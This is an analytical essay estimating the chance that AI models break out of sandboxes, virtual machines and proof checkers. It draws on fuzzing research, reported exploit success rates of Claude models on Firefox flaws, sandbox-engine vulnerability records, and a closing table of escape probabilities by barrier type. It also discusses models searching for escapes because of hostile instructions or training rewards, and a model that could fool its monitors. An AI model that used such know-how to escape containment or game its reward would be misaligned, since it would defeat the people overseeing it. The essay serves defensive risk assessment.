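A defender would struggle to find every flaw by brute force. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports experiments that took more than four years of processor time and ran fuzzers, the kind of automatic testing tool that Wasmtime's developers use, on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time requires a multiple of the previous number of machines.

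In their hypothetical example, a company stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million and finds five more, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in the same time. This favours whoever searches first, because the second searcher needs far more machines to find anything new.

The rule holds only if both sides use the same fuzzer. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) treats the discovery rate as a power law, in its simplest form R = C/tᵅ, where C is the initial rate, t is time, and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. It reports an α of 2 to 4 for a simple fuzzer and about 0.4 for participants in a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report bugs. When the search has run ten times as long, the fuzzer finds bugs at 1% of its earlier rate or less, while the bounty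 participants still find them at about 40% of theirs.

The difference is probably due to variety, since a fuzzer repeats one method while new people bring new ideas. Under the law, the total number of finds grows without limit when α is below 1. A real program has a finite number of bugs, so the law must eventually fail, but that may take many years.

Language models can behave like a fuzzer or like the crowd. One set of agents and prompts at Wasmtime stopped producing new findings within two weeks, much like a fuzzer. A series of models with different strengths should behave more like the crowd.

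A model can also search for vulnerabilities better than a fuzzer does. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes GONDAR, which uses language models to direct a search of Java programs. It found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as large-scale fuzzing and cost $2,429 to $3,051 with the leading models, compared with $3,264 for the fuzzing. With GLM-5, a model that anyone can download, it exploited 35 vulnerabilities for $392, or about $11 each. Even after a defender's fuzzer stops finding vulnerabilities, someone who searches with a model will therefore probably find more at low cost.

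### Two Claude models on the same Firefox flaws

The clearest measurement of how quickly models are improving is of the next step, turning a flaw into a working exploit. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to exploit them in a JavaScript shell, which runs the engine without the rest of the browser. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

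In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a large step towards an exploit. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

Carlini and colleagues do not give the exact number of attempts. If each model had 300, the success rate rose from 0.7% for Opus 4.6 to 60% for Mythos Preview. In ten independent attempts, Opus 4.6 would then have about a 6% chance of producing at least one exploit, and Mythos Preview would almost certainly produce one. Real attempts on the same flaw are not independent, because a model that fails once may fail again for the same reason, so these figures exaggerate the benefit of trying again.

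In a second test, the researchers ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached 3 once and never scored higher. Mythos Preview reached 5 on ten fully patched programs. Ten in 7,000 is about 0.14%, so a single run rarely gained complete control.

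Neither test measures escapes from language sandboxes in general. The testers already knew about the Firefox flaws, and both tests mainly concern memory errors, which a small interpreter or a proof checker may not have. But the results are a reason not to be reassured by an older model's failure. They also date from April 2026, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

### What a second barrier adds

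The usual advice is to put the language sandbox inside a virtual machine or container if an escape would be serious, but these barriers fail too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted eleven published vulnerabilities in five sandbox engines over the 24 months to 20 May 2026. One AI search found the same number in Wasmtime in three weeks.

| Engine | Kind | Published flaws | Possible escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
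| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Small virtual machine | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | Small virtual machine | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | Replacement kernel in an ordinary process | 3 | 0 |
| runc | Container | 4 | 4 |

For two of the seven possible escapes, researchers had shown only a memory error that might lead to one, and the study describes another as limited. The seven came from four engines over eight engine-years. I excluded libkrun, which had none, probably because few people have looked for them. The four engines averaged 0.875 possible escapes a year each, which gives an engine a 58% chance of at least one in a year. The two virtual machine engines with a record averaged 0.75 a year each, which gives a 53% chance.

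All four flaws in those two engines became public in 2026, so the average probably understates the current rate. Cloud Hypervisor's two flaws appeared 84 days apart. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think this may reflect a period of active disclosure rather than a lasting change.

Containers have a further weakness because they share the host's Linux kernel. About 3,500 Linux kernel vulnerabilities appeared in the same 24 months. Many concern hardware or features that a guest cannot reach, but any that an ordinary program can trigger may apply inside a container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so the guest would also need a flaw in the engine to get out. gVisor handles most of a program's requests itself and passes few to the host.

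#### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a language sandbox has a 20% chance of failing against a given search, and a virtual machine has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, which is a tenth of the risk with the sandbox alone.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one model attacks both barriers. Suppose that the host does not know how capable the model is. There is an even chance that it is weak, with a 2% chance of breaking each barrier, or strong, with a 38% chance against the sandbox and 18% against the virtual machine. The averages are still 20% and 10%. But the chance of breaking both is now

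0.5 × (0.02 × 0.02) + 0.5 × (0.38 × 0.18) ≈ 3.4%.

This is higher than 2% even though no flaw affects both barriers, because a model that gets past the first is probably strong. Carlini and colleagues report that one such model, Mythos Preview, combined four vulnerabilities in one browser exploit and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

The loss is greater if a single mistake, such as a careless host function with access to the internet, can open both barriers. If the chance of such a mistake is 5%, the total risk rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.034, or about 8%. Removing the careless host function would then reduce the risk more than adding a third barrier.

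Human review can also fail together with a checker. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* argues that a model trained until it defeats both the kernel and the AI systems that monitor it could probably also fool many people. The training itself would cause these failures to be correlated, and the correlation is hard to measure beforehand.

The second barrier is still worth having in all of these examples, because even at 8% the host is much safer than with the language sandbox alone. But multiplying two 10% failure rates to get 1% understates the risk.

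### Reasons to expect less harm

#### A flaw is not yet an exploit

Most bugs never become attacks. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox's developers were real, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) calculates that the campaign needed 5.1 reports for each accepted vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one. It mainly argues that finding a flaw, being able to exploit it and doing damage with it are separate matters, each with its own cost.

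The sandbox cases show that treating every published flaw as an escape would greatly overstate the risk. Only two of Wasmtime's eleven flaws in April were critical, and Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor into an exploit.

The objection is weaker for proof checkers, because an accepted proof of False is already the exploit. It is also becoming weaker for memory errors, as the Firefox results show. And a crash can be enough for a model in training if the scoring program wrongly counts it as a success.

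#### Defenders can search first

Carlini and colleagues expect better search tools to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare these tools to fuzzers, which people once feared would mostly help attackers but are now a normal part of testing. Defenders can run a model before they release their code, and Böhme and Falk's result implies that this gives them a large advantage over an attacker who later uses the same tool.

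The advantage depends on repairs keeping up with discoveries. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* estimates that expert checking for a campaign like Firefox's costs $255 to $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability, compared with an assumed $227 to $909 for the model's search. Repairs cost extra. People may therefore be the bottleneck, however cheap the search becomes. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

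Patches also have to reach users. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the engines' developers normally released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw. Some products adopted new engine versions immediately, while at least one was more than 471 days behind. During such a gap, an attacker doesn't have to search for the flaw, because the announcement describes it.

Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may have the advantage in the short term, particularly if AI companies release their models carelessly. Against small sandbox projects with few maintainers and no budget for repeated AI searches, that advantage could last for years.

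#### Most models have no reason to escape

Breaking the sandbox doesn't help a model fix a web page or add up invoices, and nearly all the code that models write is harmless to the sandbox. This is the strongest reason to think any one program is unlikely to escape, but it is a weaker reassurance for a host that runs a great many programs.

Suppose a host runs 100,000 programs a day, and in one of them each day the model spends ten minutes looking for a way out, because of a hostile instruction or an odd turn in its reasoning. That adds up to about 61 hours of searching a year. If a model finds one escape per 1,000 hours of searching in the sandbox, the chance of an escape during the year is about 6%. If the sandbox is as flawed as Rocq seems to have been in March, the chance is over 99%. These figures assume that separate short attempts are as effective as one long search, which overstates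 the model's chances because most attempts would start from the beginning.

Training is different because the reward can give the model an incentive to cheat. Suppose training ran for a hypothetical 1,000 rounds at DeepSeek's 8,192 attempts a round. An accidental escape with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would almost certainly occur, while one with a one-in-a-billion chance would have a less than 1% chance of occurring. The main danger in training is therefore short, simple cheats that the model can find by chance, unless it starts to search deliberately.

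### Estimates by type of sandbox

The last table estimates the chance that a search the size of Stérin's, 72 hours of compute, finds at least one working way past an up-to-date barrier. The ranges are judgements based on the rates and records above, not statistical intervals, and they assume the following:

- The model is about as capable as the best public models of late 2026, and somebody has told it to search.
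- It has the source code and its own copy of the system to test, but no tips from experts.
- The host uses the recommended settings and passes the guest no careless functions.
- Crashes and slow leaks through timing do not count as escapes.

| Barrier | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker of a large language alone, with known holes, such as Rust's | Over 95% | Published holes need little search |
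| Filter over a full language, such as vm2 | 80–99% | Researchers kept finding ways around earlier fixes in 2026 |
| Permission checks throughout a large library, as in Java's former sandbox | 80–99% | Dozens of past bypasses, and over 1,000 methods to check |
| Experimental type checker, such as Scala's safe mode | 40–95% | Known tracking bugs, but no deliberate search so far |
| One unverified proof kernel, such as Lean's official one | 15–70% | Eight flaws in a summer, but developers have fixed them |
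| Small interpreter with its own objects, such as Monty | 10–60% | A good design with a very short record |
| WebAssembly runtime that compiles the guest's module | 5–40% | Heavy searching since April, yet critical flaws as late as December |
| Small virtual machine | 2–15% | Few possible escapes on record, some without a working exploit |
| WebAssembly runtime inside a small virtual machine | 0.2–10% | The product of the two rows above, with an allowance for shared causes |
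| Exported proof checked by five kernels, two of them verified | 0.1–3% | A false proof must get past both verified kernels and three others |

The last row covers only proofs of false statements. People are more likely to be misled by a valid proof of the wrong statement, which the row does not include. For Scala's safe mode, an escape means that code uses a permission the type system should have denied, since the JVM would still protect memory.

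The ranges for the interpreter and for safe mode are wide because nobody has published a serious search of either. One week of searching by a strong model would narrow them more than any argument from the other cases. If that search quickly found several flaws, the estimate should move towards the top of the range even after the developers had fixed them, because Wasmtime and Lean both had further flaws beyond the first ones found. If the search found nothing, the estimate should fall, but the lower estimate would hold only until a clearly stronger model became available.

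The risk for a particular host depends on both the chance in the table and how often a model searches for a way out. If a host expects a 5% chance of one such search in a year, a barrier that fails 40% of the time has a 2% chance of letting a guest out that year. A security team that orders the search itself, or a company whose training rewards an escape, should use the table's figures or higher ones.
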